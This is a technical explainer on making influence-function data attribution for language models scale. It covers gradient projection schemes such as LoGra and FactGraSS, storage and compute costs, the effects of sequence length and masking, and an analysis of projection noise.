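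Choe and colleagues say that disk space, not compute, limited them to 1 billion tokens, and that with a petabyte of storage the same hardware could have handled more than 100 billion. At LoGra's rate, the 160 billion tokens that Chang and colleagues searched with TrackStar would need about 560 TB, more than six times the size of TrackStar's index. A pretraining set of 15 trillion tokens, the size Choe and colleagues give for Llama 3, would need more than 50 petabytes.

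Disk storage is much cheaper than GPU time, however. Choe and colleagues quote cloud prices of about $0.03 an hour for a terabyte of storage and $4 an hour for an A100. At those prices, LoGra's logging run costs about $240 and its store costs about $900 a year to keep. EK-FAC would need 11,300 GPU-hours for 256 queries, which would cost about $45,000. A single EK-FAC pass for 4 queries costs about $700, enough to cover LoGra's logging run and several months of storage.

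Once projection is this fast, the forward and backward passes take up most of the logging time, and reading from disk takes up most of the scoring time. A faster gradient compression method, such as FactGraSS, can shorten logging, but it speeds up scoring only if it also makes the stored vectors smaller.

LoGra's 81-minute scoring pass reads 3.5 TB at about 700 MB per second, a speed limited by the disk rather than the graphics processor. To reduce the delay, Choe and colleagues read the files in order through memory mapping, which avoids an extra copy in the computer's memory, and load the next batch of gradients while the processor scores the current one. This works well, since 64 times as many queries lengthen the pass by only 30% in the scoring table. However, a single query takes almost as long as 256.

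On GPT2-small, Li and colleagues searched LoGra stores of 36, 144 and 575 GiB in 16, 56 and 211 seconds, so search time grew almost in proportion to store size. The store and the curvature matrices now limit the choice of k more than the projection matrices do. Doubling both k_in and k_out doubles the size of P_in and P_out, which take only a few megabytes per layer, but it quadruples the store and the time needed to read it, and makes the curvature matrices 16 times larger.

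Later methods have therefore focused on shrinking the stored vector. LoRIF stores it as low-rank factors. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) chose the projection directions from the training gradients instead of at random, then stored only the sign of each projected number and one scale per layer. On models with 1 to 32 billion weights, their method used less than 16 KB per example and reproduced the rankings of an uncompressed EK-FAC reference about as well as other compression methods did with over 100 times as much storage. For comparison, 16 KB is about a hundredth of what LoGra stored per sequence for Llama3-8B.

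## What does sequence length change in a transformer?

LoGra stores the same number of values for every training sequence, whether the sequence has ten tokens or ten thousand. A transformer applies the same weight matrices to every token, so a layer's gradient has the same shape as its weight matrix however many tokens there are. A longer sequence adds more terms to the sum that forms this gradient.

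### From one outer product to a sum

Changing one weight changes the layer's output at all T tokens, and the chain rule adds up the effects:

G = δ_1 x_1ᵀ + δ_2 x_2ᵀ + … + δ_T x_Tᵀ.

If the two training examples in the worked example were two tokens of the same sequence, the sequence's gradient G would be the sum of their gradients. Those gradients have the rows (3, 6), (−1, −2) and (2, 0), (2, 0), so G has the rows (5, 6) and (1, −2). These rows are not multiples of each other, so G has rank two and is not the outer product of any single pair of vectors. Summing the activations and the output gradients separately gives (3, 2) and (4, 0). Their outer product has the rows (12, 8) and (0, 0), which differs from G because it also multiplies the first token's activations by the second token's output gradient and vice versa.

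Each outer product has rank one, so the sum has rank at most min(T, d_in, d_out). In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a 512-token sequence gives a gradient of rank at most 512. After projection to 64 × 64, the rank is at most 64, and a 64-token sequence can reach that limit. Real gradients tend to be well approximated by matrices of much lower rank than these limits, and LoRIF's storage relies on this.

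The dot product of two examples becomes a double sum over pairs of tokens, with s running over one sequence and t over the other:

g · g′ = Σ_s Σ_t (x_s · x′_t)(δ_s · δ′_t).

Two sequences of 512 tokens each have 512 × 512 = 262,144 token pairs. At 8,193 multiplications per pair in the same layer, the factorized form takes about 2.1 billion multiplications, whereas multiplying two finished gradient matrices entry by entry takes 16.8 million. The factorized form takes fewer multiplications only up to 45 tokens per sequence.

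A pair of tokens in the double sum adds a lot to the score when the layer's input activations are similar at both tokens and the loss gradients with respect to its output point in similar directions. One strong pair can produce the same total as thousands of weak ones.

### Storing the tokens or storing the sum

An attribution store can keep the projected vectors of every token, which takes T(k_in + k_out) numbers per layer, or the summed matrix, which takes k_in·k_out. The two are equal at

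T = k_in·k_out / (k_in + k_out),

which is 32 tokens when k_in = k_out = 64. Without projection, the break-even point for the 4,096-by-4,096 layer is 2,048 tokens. It is so much lower after projection because shrinking both sides by a factor f makes the token vectors f times smaller but the summed matrix f² times smaller.

| Tokens | Token vectors, unprojected | Full gradient | Token vectors, 64 per side | Summed matrix, 64 × 64 |
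|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 16.8 million | 128 | 4,096 |
| 32 | 262,144 | 16.8 million | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 512 | 4.2 million | 16.8 million | 65,536 | 4,096 |
| 2,048 | 16.8 million | 16.8 million | 262,144 | 4,096 |

For text cut into sequences of 512 tokens, storing the sum is clearly better than storing the token vectors. LoGra's projected gradients for a billion tokens take up about 3.1 TB. Keeping the token vectors instead would take about 50 TB and slow down queries. Token vectors are better for very short examples, such as captions or one-line questions with one-line answers, and for examples that consist of a single input vector. They also become competitive when the projection is large. With 1,024 numbers per side, the break-even point is 512 tokens.

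The summed matrix has a fixed size, so for a given corpus, longer sequences make the store smaller. Cutting the same billion tokens into sequences of 2,048 tokens instead of 512 would reduce LoGra's 3.1 TB to about 0.8 TB, while sequences of 128 would raise it to about 12 TB. Longer sequences also make the scores coarser, because each score covers more text, and they sum more terms into the same 4,096 numbers per layer.

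Summing the projected outer products takes little compute. Hu and colleagues give its complexity as O(T·k_in·k_out), compared with O(T·d_in·d_out) for the full gradient. For 512 tokens in the 4,096-by-4,096 layer, that is 2.1 million multiplications instead of 8.6 billion, and the ratio is the same at any length. Li and colleagues write the sum as one matrix product, the transpose of the T-by-k_out matrix of projected output gradients times the T-by-k_in matrix of projected activations. Graphics processors are built for this operation, and it avoids forming each token's outer product separately.

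### Saving gradients during training

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, met the choice between tokens and sums from a different direction. They object that the usual influence score depends only on the final weights, so two copies of a document get the same score even if training used one at the start and the other at the end. They want to estimate how the query's loss would change if the example were missing from the one training step that used it. To first order, that is

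η · g_teᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) g_tr,

where s is the step that used the example, T here is the number of training steps, H_k is the Hessian at step k and η_k is that step's size. Each factor in brackets describes how one later step changes the effect of the removal. Everything except g_te is independent of the query, so Wang and colleagues compute it once per training example, call it the data value embedding, and answer queries with a dot product.

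The formula uses g_tr computed at the model's weights at step s. Training overwrites those weights immediately, so the method must save the gradients during training. As in LoGra, the outer-product form avoids running a separate backward pass and storing a model-sized vector on disk for each example.

For data without a sequence dimension, Wang and colleagues store the pair (x, δ), which takes d_in + d_out numbers per layer instead of d_in·d_out. For sequences, they advise storing the gradient itself once the square of the length exceeds d_in·d_out, which in a 4,096-by-4,096 layer happens beyond 4,096 tokens. But the gradient already takes less space than the pairs beyond 2,048 tokens, so between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens their rule can use up to twice the necessary space. For large models, they also project both x and δ, using the same identity as LoGra.

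Li and colleagues describe this factorization as keeping the token dimension for sequence data. In the language-model experiment, however, Wang and colleagues saved one projected vector per example for Pythia-410M, trained on 1% of a large text collection called the Pile. The saved vectors took up 171 GB, compared with 170 GB for LoGra with the same projected dimension of 1,024.

Preparation was faster than with LoGra, which needs a new pass over all the training data with the finished model and processed about 42 examples per second. The data value embeddings are computed from gradients already on disk, at 668 examples per second and in less than 1 GB of graphics memory. This comparison leaves out the work of saving gradients during training, which Wang and colleagues treat as negligible because the disk writes run in the background. The method also needs access to the training run. If only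 checkpoints were saved, Wang and colleagues suggest treating the training between consecutive checkpoints as a single step.

The accuracy test used a small network on a tenth of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with full gradients and no projection, so it doesn't cover sequences. The estimates correlated well with the measured effect of removing each of 100 examples, while ordinary influence scores correlated very weakly. The test doesn't show whether this advantage carries over to summed and projected language-model gradients, and repeating the removals for a large language model would take too much computation.

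### Padding, masking and truncation

The sum over tokens covers every token the software passes in. A language model predicts the next token at each position, and its loss sums over these predictions. Because attention lets later positions read earlier ones, the output gradient δ_t includes contributions from the prediction at position t and from every later prediction that depends on position t.

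Sequences in a batch must have equal lengths, so software pads the short ones with a dummy token. If the loss ignores the dummy tokens and no real token attends to them, their output gradients are zero, so their outer products add nothing to the sum. Code that stores token vectors would still waste space on them unless it dropped them. If the loss mistakenly includes the dummy tokens, every short example gains similar spurious terms, which makes short examples look related to one another.

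Masking the loss means counting only some of the predictions. Li and colleagues did this for their two large models, which were fine-tuned on conversations, and computed gradients only from the loss on the assistant's tokens. Most of the outer products at the user's tokens remain in the sum, because the question affects the answer and the loss on the answer sends gradients back to the question's positions. The clearest exception is the MLP in the last block, whose output at a position affects only the prediction at that position. In Llama3-8B, this applies to three of the 96 MLP layers. With masking, the score measures how an example taught the model to answer, given the question, rather than how it taught the model to produce the whole conversation. The masked gradients match the real training updates only if the fine-tuning run used the same mask.

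Truncation drops everything after a fixed number of tokens. Li and colleagues truncated the training examples for OLMo-3-7B to 1,024 tokens and those for Apertus-70B to 512 to save time, since every token must go through a forward and a backward pass. Computing and storing the gradients still took about 68 hours for OLMo's 2.2 million examples, and at least 180 hours on two H200 processors for Apertus's 3.8 million.

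Truncating a sequence to 1,024 tokens drops the later terms of the gradient sum and also changes the terms that remain. The input activations of the remaining tokens stay the same, because a token never attends to later ones, but their output gradients lose the contributions from predictions beyond the cut. An early sentence that mattered mainly because it set up a conclusion beyond the cut therefore contributes less to the gradient.

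Truncation could matter a good deal for OLMo-3-7B because its examples train a "thinking" model, which reasons at length before answering. It may remove the final answer along with much of the reasoning. If an example's prompt fills the whole window and only assistant tokens count toward the loss, its gradient is zero and no query can retrieve it. The tail-patch test would not reveal this problem if its training step used the same truncated text, since the missing part would affect neither the ranking nor the test. A direct check would be to score a sample of long examples with and without truncation and compare the rankings.

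In their GPT2-small experiments, Li and colleagues instead join all the training text and divide it into sequences of exactly 512 tokens, which avoids padding and truncation. A sequence may then contain the end of one article and the start of another, and its score applies to the whole sequence rather than to either article.

### Which token caused the match

Once a store has added up the outer products, it can give a total for each example but not the tokens responsible. With the token vectors, the total splits exactly. Let Q be the query's projected gradient as a k_out × k_in matrix, after multiplication by the curvature term. Token t then contributes

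(P_out δ_t)ᵀ Q (P_in x_t),

and these contributions add up to the example's score. A user does not need to store the vectors of every training example to get them. The summed store can pick the top ten examples, and running the model again on those ten recovers their token vectors at the cost of ten forward and backward passes.

The formula above groups the gradient by position, so token t gets credit for every later prediction that its activations influenced. Because the loss is a sum over predictions, the gradient can also be grouped by predicted token, which gives different results. The gradient of one prediction's loss includes outer products from its own position and all earlier ones. Both groupings add up to the same G, but the stored pairs (x_t, δ_t) provide only the first, since δ_t already sums the contributions from later predictions.

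*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) uses influence functions to score fine-tuning data by whole example, by stretch of reasoning (such as a verification step), and by single token. It scores tokens because words like "wait" often mark a turn in a long chain of reasoning, and a score for the whole example can't show whether such a word mattered. It derives the token scores from the fact that a language model generates one token at a time, which points to the second grouping.

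Influence scores also sum over the query's tokens. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) compares EK-FAC with its own method, which estimates influence without a Hessian, on 400 training sequences. The EK-FAC code summed scores over the entire completion, so it could show each training token's influence only on the completion as a whole. The paper's method can colour the tokens in either sequence by their influence on the whole of the other. The most influential sequences shared many tokens with the completion, which agrees with earlier EK-FAC results on small models, though that earlier work found more abstract similarities in larger models. The double sum over training and query tokens may explain the overlap, because the same word in two sequences tends to produce similar activations, at least in the early layers.

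Token-level scores can also be computed without gradient factors. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) scores each training token by the absolute difference in its log-probability between models updated with the query. In its examples, the scores highlighted first-person narration for a query about style and a phrase about the city of Rome for a factual query. The method needs no gradient store, but the updated models have to process every candidate sequence again for each query.

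### Longer sequences and larger gradients

Sequence length also affects the size of the gradient, and a large gradient tends to score highly against many queries. When the loss is a sum over tokens, the norm of the gradient grows like √T if the outer products of different tokens point in unrelated directions, and like T if they all point the same way. A sequence of 512 tokens would then have a gradient two to four times as large as that of a sequence of 128 similar tokens. If the software averages the loss over tokens instead, it divides the gradient by T, and the longer sequence's gradient is between half as large and equally large. The choice between summing and averaging can therefore bias a ranking towards long or short examples.

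The published evidence concerns large gradients more than length itself. Hu and colleagues, working with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, note that plain influence scores often favour outliers with very large gradients, such as error messages, ASCII codes and repeated words. They removed these by hand before choosing an example to show. When Wang and colleagues queried GPT-2 with a passage about a military video game, the influence function ranked a passage about popular music second, which they suspect reflects the same bias. Repeated words fit the calculation above because each repetition may produce nearly the same outer product, which makes the sum grow like T rather than √T.

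TrackStar deals with this by scaling every gradient to the same norm, which removes the effect of length on the norm but also discards any real information in it. Training takes larger steps on examples with larger gradients, at least under plain gradient descent, so some of the advantage of large gradients reflects real influence. The LDS results on GPT2-small can't show how much of the advantage comes from length, because all their training sequences and queries have 512 tokens.

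## How much noise does two-sided projection add compared with dense projection?

Two-sided projection gives the correct dot product on average, but in the worked example the four possible draws gave 24, 0, −8 and 0 for a true value of 4. At the same k, its estimates are no more spread out than those from dense projection for some pairs of gradients, but eight to eleven times as spread out for others.

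### The variance of an estimated dot product

A dense Gaussian projection estimates g · g′ by averaging k terms, one for each row of P. If a is a row of independent standard normal numbers, its term is (a · g)(a · g′). The two factors are normal variables with variances |g|² and |g′|² and covariance g · g′, where |g| is the length of g. Their product has mean g · g′ and variance |g|²|g′|² + (g · g′)². The rows are independent, so averaging divides the variance by k:

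dense variance = (|g|²|g′|² + (g · g′)²) / k.

For a single token, two-sided projection estimates x · x′ from k_in rows, estimates δ · δ′ from k_out rows, and multiplies the two results. Each estimate has the dense variance for its own side:

V_in = (|x|²|x′|² + (x · x′)²) / k_in

V_out = (|δ|²|δ′|² + (δ · δ′)²) / k_out.

Because the two estimates are independent, the mean square of their product is the product of their mean squares, (V_in + (x · x′)²)(V_out + (δ · δ′)²). Subtracting the squared mean, (x · x′)²(δ · δ′)², leaves

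two-sided variance = V_in·V_out + V_in·(δ · δ′)² + V_out·(x · x′)².

The first term shrinks like 1/k, as the dense variance does. The second is the input side's error multiplied by the true match on the output side, and it shrinks only like 1/k_in. The third swaps the two sides and shrinks like 1/k_out.

### Three cases

Take vectors of length 1 and k_in = k_out = 64, so that k = 4,096. "Unrelated" means perpendicular.

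| Pair of gradients | True dot product | Standard deviation, two-sided | Standard deviation, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 0.25 | 0.022 |
| Unrelated on both sides | 0 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Same input, unrelated output | 0 | 0.13 | 0.016 |

The error is largest for identical gradients, but it does little harm there, because a score of 1 ± 0.25 is still far above the scores of unrelated examples. The error in the last row is more harmful, because the inputs match while the output gradients are unrelated. After projection to 64 numbers, two unrelated output gradients have an accidental overlap of about 1/√64, or 1/8. If the inputs are unrelated too, their overlap is also about 1/8, and the product is only about 1/64. If the inputs match, the input factor is about 1, so the full 1/8 remains in the score.

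Reducing the noise in this case to the dense level would require raising k_out from 64 to about 4,200. The mirror case, with the same output gradient and unrelated inputs, would require the same increase in k_in. In a 4,096-by-4,096 layer, the enlarged side would then not be compressed at all. The first case is likely to be common in language models, because different sequences often share words.

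### From noisy scores to a noisy ranking

A ranking depends on the differences between scores, and some errors cancel in those differences because every example is projected with the same matrices. For a fixed query gradient g′ and projection matrix P (P_in ⊗ P_out in the two-sided case), the error in the score of a training gradient g is g · e, where e = (PᵀP − I)g′. Since e is the same for every training example, two examples with nearly the same gradient get nearly the same error.

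When a group of examples all share the query's input activations x, each example's estimated score is |P_in x|² times its estimated output match. The first factor might be 0.8 or 1.2 instead of 1, but it is the same for the whole group, so it can't change the order within the group. It can still move the group up or down relative to other examples.

The errors on the output side differ from example to example, so the ranking among examples that share an input is only as accurate as a 64-dimensional projection of their output gradients. Suppose that 20,000 training examples share the query's input and have unrelated output gradients. Their true scores are all zero, but their estimated scores spread around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/8. An example with a true score of 0.3 would, on average, rank below more than a hundred of them. With a dense projection of the same size (4,096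 numbers), it would almost certainly rank above them all.

Summing scores over layers reduces the relative noise, because each layer has its own matrices and the errors are therefore independent between layers. If L layers matter equally, the total score grows like L and its error like √L. Over the 96 MLP layers of Llama3-8B, the relative error of 0.13 would shrink to about 0.013. The reduction is smaller if a few layers have much larger gradients than the rest. Dense projection benefits equally, so its noise remains about eight times lower. Measuring how much these errors lower ranking quality requires the LDS and tail-patch tests.

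### Sums over tokens

The three cases describe single outer products. For two sequences, the estimate sums over all pairs of tokens, and every pair uses the same P_in and P_out, so how much the errors cancel depends on how different the tokens are.

If every token contributes the same outer product, the sum is a multiple of it, and the relative errors are the ones in the table above. At the other extreme, two sequences of T tokens contain the same T unrelated inputs, and all their output gradients are unrelated. Each token then has one partner with the same input in the other sequence. These T pairs have errors of about 1/8 each, which add up to about √T/8. The other pairs have errors of about 1/64 each, which add up to about T/64. Both gradients have length √T, so dividing by the product of their lengths gives errors of 1/(8√T) and 1/64. The first shrinks as T grows, and the second is the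 error of dense projection.

The same calculation for identical sequences gives the other column below. All figures are standard deviations for gradients scaled to length 1.

| Unrelated tokens per sequence | Identical sequences | Same inputs, unrelated outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.091 | 0.047 |
| 64 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| 512 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| Dense projection, any number | 0.022 | 0.016 |

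With 512 unrelated tokens, two-sided projection is almost as accurate as dense projection. Real gradients are nearly low-rank, so the upper rows are probably closer to practice. This creates a tension for methods like LoRIF, because the gradients that compress best into low-rank factors are also the ones for which two-sided projection is noisiest.

### Guarantees for Kronecker-structured projections

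The variance describes the typical error for one pair of vectors, while Johnson-Lindenstrauss-style guarantees bound the error for many vectors at once. Most such guarantees for Kronecker-structured projections come from work on tensors, which are arrays with any number of indices (a matrix has two).

Jin, Kolda and Ward (2019), in *Faster Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms via Kronecker Products*, analysed a transform that randomly flips the signs of each side's entries, applies a Fourier transform to each side, and keeps a random selection of entries of the Kronecker product. By their bound, preserving the lengths of n vectors with N entries each to within a factor of 1 ± ε takes about log³(n)·log(N)/ε² numbers, compared with log(n)/ε² for a dense Gaussian projection. They attribute the extra logarithms in n to a loss of randomness. For a 4,096-by-4,096 layer, the two sides use 8,192 random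 signs, whereas a standard fast transform would use 16.8 million. The three authors suspect that the bound is pessimistic but consider some loss unavoidable.

Their result holds for arbitrary vectors, so it covers gradients summed over tokens. *Guarantees for the Kronecker Fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform* (2019) gives a separate bound for vectors that are themselves Kronecker products, such as the gradient at a single token. *Tensorized Random Projections* (2020) bounds the variance of random projections whose rows have tensor structure. These bounds fall as k grows but rise exponentially with the number of sides, which is a small problem for a weight matrix because it has only two sides.

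Unlike all of these, LoGra combines each of its 64 input rows with each of its 64 output rows. A Khatri-Rao sketch pairs row i on the input side only with row i on the output side, so each number comes from its own pair of random rows, and 4,096 numbers require 4,096 rows per side. For a single token with Gaussian rows, the Khatri-Rao sketch reduces the standard deviation from LoGra's 0.13 to 0.027 in the same-input case and from 0.25 to 0.044 for identical gradients.

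A two-sided Khatri-Rao sketch needs about log(1/q)/ε² + log²(1/q)/ε rows to preserve one vector's length within relative error ε with failure probability q. A dense projection needs only the first term. Preserving the length of every vector in an r-dimensional subspace is harder. Beretta and Musco (2026) proved in *A Tight Analysis of Khatri-Rao Oblivious Subspace Embeddings* that about r/ε² rows are enough, up to a factor of log³(r/(εq)). The best earlier bound for two sides grew like r^1.5.

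With 4,096 rows per side, each token takes 33.6 million multiplications, twice as many as building the full gradient. One compromise is to use four independent 32 × 32 projections, which also produce 4,096 numbers. This lowers the same-input error from 0.13 to 0.09 but doubles LoGra's projection work.

*Lower Memory Oblivious (Tensor) Subspace Embeddings with Fewer Random Bits* (Iwen, Needell and colleagues, 2019) contains the closest general result to LoGra's scheme. Its method projects each side of a tensor separately, flattens the result, and applies another random projection. In its bound, the product of the projected side dimensions grows like 1/ε^(2d) for a tensor with d sides, and the last projection can then shrink the vector to about r/ε² numbers. The theorem requires at least three sides and a subspace whose basis vectors are not too similar, so it does not apply directly to a weight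 matrix. Setting d = 2 would give 1/ε⁴, which agrees with the variance formula. When one side matches, halving the error takes four times as many rows on the other side. Either side can be the one that matches, so k must grow by a factor of 16, compared with a factor of four for dense projection.

### Why a preserved dot product does not guarantee a preserved influence score

These results are enough for GradDot, which uses only dot products. Influence scores also include a curvature term, but researchers still cite Johnson and Lindenstrauss to justify the projection. *Under the Influence* (2026), which evaluates influence functions on models with around 10⁸ weights, justifies it on the ground that random projection approximately preserves inner products in expectation. That argument would work if the method multiplied each full gradient by H^(−1/2) before projecting it, because the influence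 score is the plain dot product of two gradients multiplied this way. In practice the projection has to come first, and the method inverts PHPᵀ instead.

Projection can preserve dot products exactly and still distort influence scores, as an example with two weights shows. Let H be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 100, and let P be a single row of random signs, either (1, 1) or (1, −1). If the query and a training example both have the gradient (1, 0), their dot product is 1, and either choice of P preserves it. The true influence is also 1, but PHPᵀ is 1 + 100 = 101, so the projected influence is 1/101, about a hundred times too small. If both gradients are (0, 1) instead, the dot product is again preserved and the true influence is 1/100, but the projected influence is still 1/101. The two projected scores are therefore equal, although the true ones differ by a factor of 100.

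In an appendix to the GraSS paper, Hu and colleagues explain that the error arises because multiplying a vector by the curvature matrix H can move it out of the subspace spanned by the rows of P, and PHPᵀ ignores the part that leaves. In the example, H turns (1, 1) into (1, 100). Nothing leaves the subspace if the rows of P are eigenvectors of H, because H only rescales them. LoGra's option of using principal components is meant to approximate this condition.

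*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how large k must be for gradients in the range of the curvature matrix. This range contains every training gradient if the matrix is the average of the gradients' outer products. Without further measures, the projected scores are exact for all gradients in the range if P sends no non-zero vector in it to zero, which requires k to be at least the rank of the matrix. With a smaller k, some gradient has a positive influence on itself but a projected score of zero, so no bound on the relative error can hold for every pair. In large models the rank is typically close to the number of training examples, so a few thousand numbers per layer are too few for a store of two million sequences.

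Damping changes the requirement. Most methods already add a small multiple of the identity to the curvature matrix, replacing H with H + λI, so that they can invert it safely. The relevant quantity is then the effective dimension,

d_λ = Σ_j h_j / (h_j + λ),

where h_j are the eigenvalues of the curvature matrix. An eigenvalue far above λ adds nearly 1 to the sum, and one far below λ adds almost nothing. Hu, Hu and colleagues prove that a dense k of about d_λ/ε² is enough, and that a Gaussian projection can't do better in the worst case. Their ε measures the error relative to the geometric mean of the two gradients' undamped influences on themselves. In the example with two weights, λ = 100 lowers the effective dimension from 2 to about 0.5. The true scores become 1/101 and 1/200 and both projected scores become 1/201, so the worst error falls from a factor of 100 to a factor of 2.

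For two-sided projection, they assume that the curvature matrix is a Kronecker product of an input-side and an output-side matrix. Each side then needs a number of rows proportional to its own effective dimension divided by ε², so k grows like 1/ε⁴. They argue that a tighter proof would not remove this growth, because each side has to reach accuracy ε separately. The theorem does not describe LoGra exactly, because LoGra builds its curvature matrix from the projected gradients, and that matrix generally does not factorize.

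The gradient of a new query can also have a component outside the range of the curvature matrix. This component doesn't affect a training example's true influence, but projection mixes it with the rest of the gradient, so some of it leaks into the score. The bound on this leakage again requires k to grow with the rank, even with damping. The two-sided version of the bound covers only query gradients that are a single outer product, which excludes those of ordinary text sequences.

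Choe and colleagues also use damping to justify projection. They show that damping multiplies the contribution of each eigenvector of H by h_j/(h_j + λ), the same factor that appears in the effective dimension, and they describe projection as a hard version of this soft cut-off. This argument supports the principal-component version of LoGra better than the random version they used for language models, because the rows of a random projection mix eigenvectors with large and small eigenvalues.

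Hu, Hu and colleagues tested their theory on three small image classifiers with 5,000 training examples each. The 95th percentile of the error began to fall once k was about as large as the effective dimension, and the leakage shrank quickly as k grew. These experiments used a sparse projection of the whole gradient, so they do not measure the extra error from projecting each side separately. The projected scores matched the unprojected ones best under strong damping (large λ), but attribution quality, measured by LDS, usually peaked at an intermediate λ.

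## What do masking and sparse projection add in the factorized GraSS method?

Two-sided projection becomes more accurate as P_in and P_out gain rows, but LoGra must multiply each extra row by every token's vectors. Hu and colleagues reduce this work with two operations that take little compute. Masking keeps some entries of a vector and drops the rest, and the sparse Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform (SJLT) adds the remaining entries together in random groups. Their general method, GraSS, applies these operations to any gradient. FactGraSS, the version for linear layers, never forms the full gradient.

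### Masking first, then the sparse transform

SJLT assigns each input position a random slot among the k outputs and a random sign, and uses the same assignments for all examples. To project a gradient, it starts from k zeros, multiplies each entry by its assigned sign, and adds the result to the entry's slot. The first flattened gradient in the worked example is (3, −1, 6, −2). With k = 2, if the first and fourth entries go to slot 1 with signs + and −, and the other two go to slot 2 with sign +, the result is (3 + 2, −1 + 6) = (5, 5). Each non-zero entry requires one addition, regardless of k.

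Hu and colleagues chose SJLT partly because per-example gradients can contain many zeros. ReLU, a common activation function, turns every negative number into zero, and the chain rule carries those zeros into the gradient. Averaging over a batch loses this sparsity because each example has its zeros in different places. The sparsity probably helps less with language models. GPT-2 uses a smoother activation function that gives small but non-zero outputs for most negative inputs, and summing over tokens replaces more of the zeros with non-zero values.

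SJLT must process all p entries of a gradient that has no zeros, so GraSS masks the gradient first. A random mask keeps a set of positions chosen in advance and drops the rest. Hu and colleagues justify masking by the redundancy of trained networks, in which a small share of the weights accounts for most of what the network does. If P only selects entries, PHPᵀ is the block of the Hessian for the selected weights, so the masked score is the influence score of a model whose other weights are frozen.

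GraSS masks the gradient to an intermediate length above k and lets SJLT do the rest. Hu and colleagues tested it with TRAK on ResNet-9, using two classes of CIFAR-10 and k = 8,192:

| Compression | LDS | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast transform (FJLT) on the full gradient | 0.475 | 81.9 s |
| SJLT on the full gradient | 0.475 | 17.5 s |
| Random mask alone | 0.424 | 0.13 s |
| GraSS, random mask to 32,768 entries, then SJLT | 0.455 | 0.40 s |

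GraSS recovers about 60% of the accuracy that the mask alone gives up, and it is about 200 times faster than FJLT.

### Why SJLT cannot simply replace LoGra's matrices

Replacing the Gaussian matrices P_in and P_out with SJLT greatly reduces the number of operations, but it made compression slower on GPT2-small. Hu and colleagues measured 133 to 137 seconds with SJLT, compared with 20 to 22 for LoGra. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and k = 64 × 64, SJLT needs 4,096 additions per token on each side and 4,096 multiplications to combine the two short vectors. That is 12,288 operations in all, compared with 528,384 for LoGra.

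Graphics processors multiply dense matrices with highly tuned routines that read memory in order. SJLT writes to scattered places in memory, and parallel threads that add to the same slot delay each other, especially when there are few slots. Hu and colleagues wrote low-level SJLT code to reduce these delays, but the dense routine is still faster on a problem as small as shrinking 4,096 numbers to 64.

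SJLT becomes worthwhile on larger problems, such as projecting the layer's full gradient, but building that gradient takes 32 times as many multiplications as LoGra's entire projection.

### FactGraSS step by step

FactGraSS builds a gradient of intermediate size, large enough for SJLT and small enough to be cheap. For each linear layer and each example, it works as follows:

1. Run the example forward and backward and capture x_t and δ_t for every token, as in LoGra.
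2. Keep k′ entries of each x_t and k′ entries of each δ_t. The positions are the same for every token and every example.
3. Multiply each retained entry of x_t by each retained entry of δ_t, and add the results over the tokens. This gives a k′ × k′ matrix.
4. Flatten the matrix and apply SJLT once, which leaves k numbers to store.

The matrix in step 3 is an exact block of the layer's gradient. In their FactGraSS experiments, Hu and colleagues set k′ to twice the side length of LoGra's projected gradient. For k = 64 × 64, k′ is 128, so the block has 16,384 entries, and SJLT adds about four of them into each stored number.

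The order of the steps in FactGraSS removes both obstacles. For a 512-token sequence, the failed swap runs SJLT 1,024 times on vectors of 4,096 entries. FactGraSS runs it once on a vector of 16,384 entries, so it needs 1/256 as many scattered additions.

FactGraSS should also be less noisy than LoGra at the same k. LoGra's noise distorts a ranking most when two examples share an input but have unrelated output gradients, because LoGra compares those gradients using only 64 numbers. FactGraSS uses 128 before applying SJLT. If the vectors' entries are all of similar size, this lowers the standard deviation of the noise from 0.13 to about 0.09, including a small contribution from SJLT.

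### Random masks

How well a mask works depends heavily on whether the entries are of similar size. Like a Gaussian projection, a random mask preserves dot products on average if the result is divided by the share of entries kept. In the worked example, a mask can keep one entry of x and one entry of δ in four ways. The scaled estimates are 24, −8, 0 and 0, which average to the true value of 4.

A mask's error around that average depends on how evenly a vector's length is spread over its entries. If all entries of x have the same size, a mask reproduces x · x exactly, whereas a Gaussian projection to 128 numbers is off by about 12%. If one entry out of 4,096 holds nearly all the length, a mask of 128 entries misses it 31 times out of 32, and every match that depends on that entry is lost. A Gaussian projection mixes all the entries, so its error doesn't depend on the spread.

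Zhang and Amiri (2025), in *Toward Efficient Influence Function*, tested random masking alone, which they call dropout. They fine-tuned RoBERTa with LoRA on data in which they had flipped 20% of the labels, then used influence scores to find the flipped examples. In eight comparisons over four data sets, the detection scores for masking and Gaussian projection differed by at most 0.01, often less than the spread across five runs. Zhang and Amiri also derive a smaller upper bound on the error for masking, but this compares only worst cases and does not show that masking is more accurate. Their experiments suggest that the two are about equally accurate. They mask the gradient after computing it, which is practical because LoRA's matrices are small, whereas FactGraSS masks x and δ before forming the gradient.

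### Learned masks

Hu and colleagues also offer a selective mask, which chooses positions by optimization. Each linear layer gets one adjustable score for every input and every output. A sigmoid turns these scores into weights between 0 and 1, and multiplying x and δ by the weights gives softly masked versions, x̂ and δ̂. Training raises the correlation, averaged over queries, between the GradDot scores computed from the original vectors and those computed from the masked vectors. A penalty on the sum of the weights pushes most of them towards zero. After training, the method can keep the k′ highest-scoring positions in each of x and δ.

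Computed naively, every GradDot score would need two full gradients. The outer-product form replaces each score with a product of two dot products:

original score = (x · x′)(δ · δ′)

masked score = (x̂ · x̂′)(δ̂ · δ̂′).

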